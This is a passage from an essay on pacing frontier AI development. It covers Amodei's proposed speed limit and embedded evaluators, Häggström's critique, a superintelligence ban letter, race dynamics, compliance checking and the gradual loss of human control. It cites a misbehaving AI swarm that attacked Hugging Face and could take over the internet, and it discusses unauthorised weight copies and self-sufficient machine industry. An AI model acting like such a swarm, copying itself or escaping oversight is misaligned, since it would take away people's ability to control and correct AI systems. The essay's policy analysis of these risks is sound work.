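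That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees at each company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

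By December, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had promised to admit some too. The White House had signed an accord with AI companies that recommends similar steps, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The speed limit existed only as an experiment at Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

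In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls this 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would then add 84 days, while Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. Gaining even one year would require waits of about 61 days each. The real delay would be shorter still, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Amodei does call the wait a first small step.

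Häggström would stop the race altogether. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, comes closer to that in an open letter. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reports more than 50,000 signatures. The ban would cover very intelligent systems even if they depended on people completely, but it could miss a self-sufficient network of factories that was only moderately intelligent. Selection might still act on such a network.

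### The price of waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so any delay might lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay postponed cures that would have saved a tenth of them, 6 million more people would die. That equals the expected number of deaths from a 0.075% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. On these assumptions, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

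A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are well worth studying.

Banning only self-sufficient systems would sacrifice far fewer benefits than a broader ban. Most of the medical benefits would remain, because a model can design drugs in a data centre that people maintain. Companies would lose the savings from automating the last few jobs, and nobody could send self-maintaining factories to places where people can't work.

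Competition makes it hard for AI developers to adopt even a restriction that would burden them little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly expect to need a slowdown. Each would prefer that everyone slowed down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind without making its rivals any safer. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic adds to this pressure by racing to the front to set a good example. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading lab's example has more influence.

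Governments face the same problem. In Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Donald Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, and that complaint has some basis in the plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown. These restrictions would make slowing down safer for American companies, but they give China less reason to slow down too.

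### Checking that everyone complies

An agreement would be easier to keep if each side could see what the others were doing. Mines and chip plants are hard to hide, and thousands of suppliers would know about an attempt to build a self-sufficient industry. Self-improvement in software, however, happens inside a company's data centres and can look like ordinary research. Evaluators with employee-level access could tell the difference more often than outsiders, but the public would still depend on what the company allowed the evaluators to publish, as with METR's redacted October assessment of Anthropic.

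Unauthorised copies would be even harder to find, because a model's weights can fit on a few disks. So inspectors could enforce a ban on physical self-sufficiency more easily than the Beijing red line on copying.

### Dependence that wears away

People might also lose control of AI systems without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose keeping the machines running takes 1,000 essential jobs, all done by people today, and companies automate 5% of the remaining ones each year. People would do about 100 of these jobs after 45 years and about ten after 90. The people in those last ten jobs could still stop the machines, so employment figures would greatly understate how much control remained.

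But that control might be hard to use. Krawczuk's monitored and deskilled workers might follow a system's instructions without knowing what their own step was for, so they wouldn't know when to refuse. Everyone else might rely on the same machines for food and heating, and stopping the system would then hurt people too. A law could reserve certain jobs for people, but companies would have a reason to lobby against it every year, and the case for it would look weaker the longer nothing went wrong.

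A ban also has to last as long as the danger does. If some government or company had a 1% chance of abandoning it each year, its chance of lasting 500 years would be less than 1%. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 50,000, the same reliability a control method would need. But breaking the ban would not have to be fatal, because a self-sufficient industry would probably take years to build, and until it was finished its builders would still need suppliers, whom other people could persuade or force to stop.
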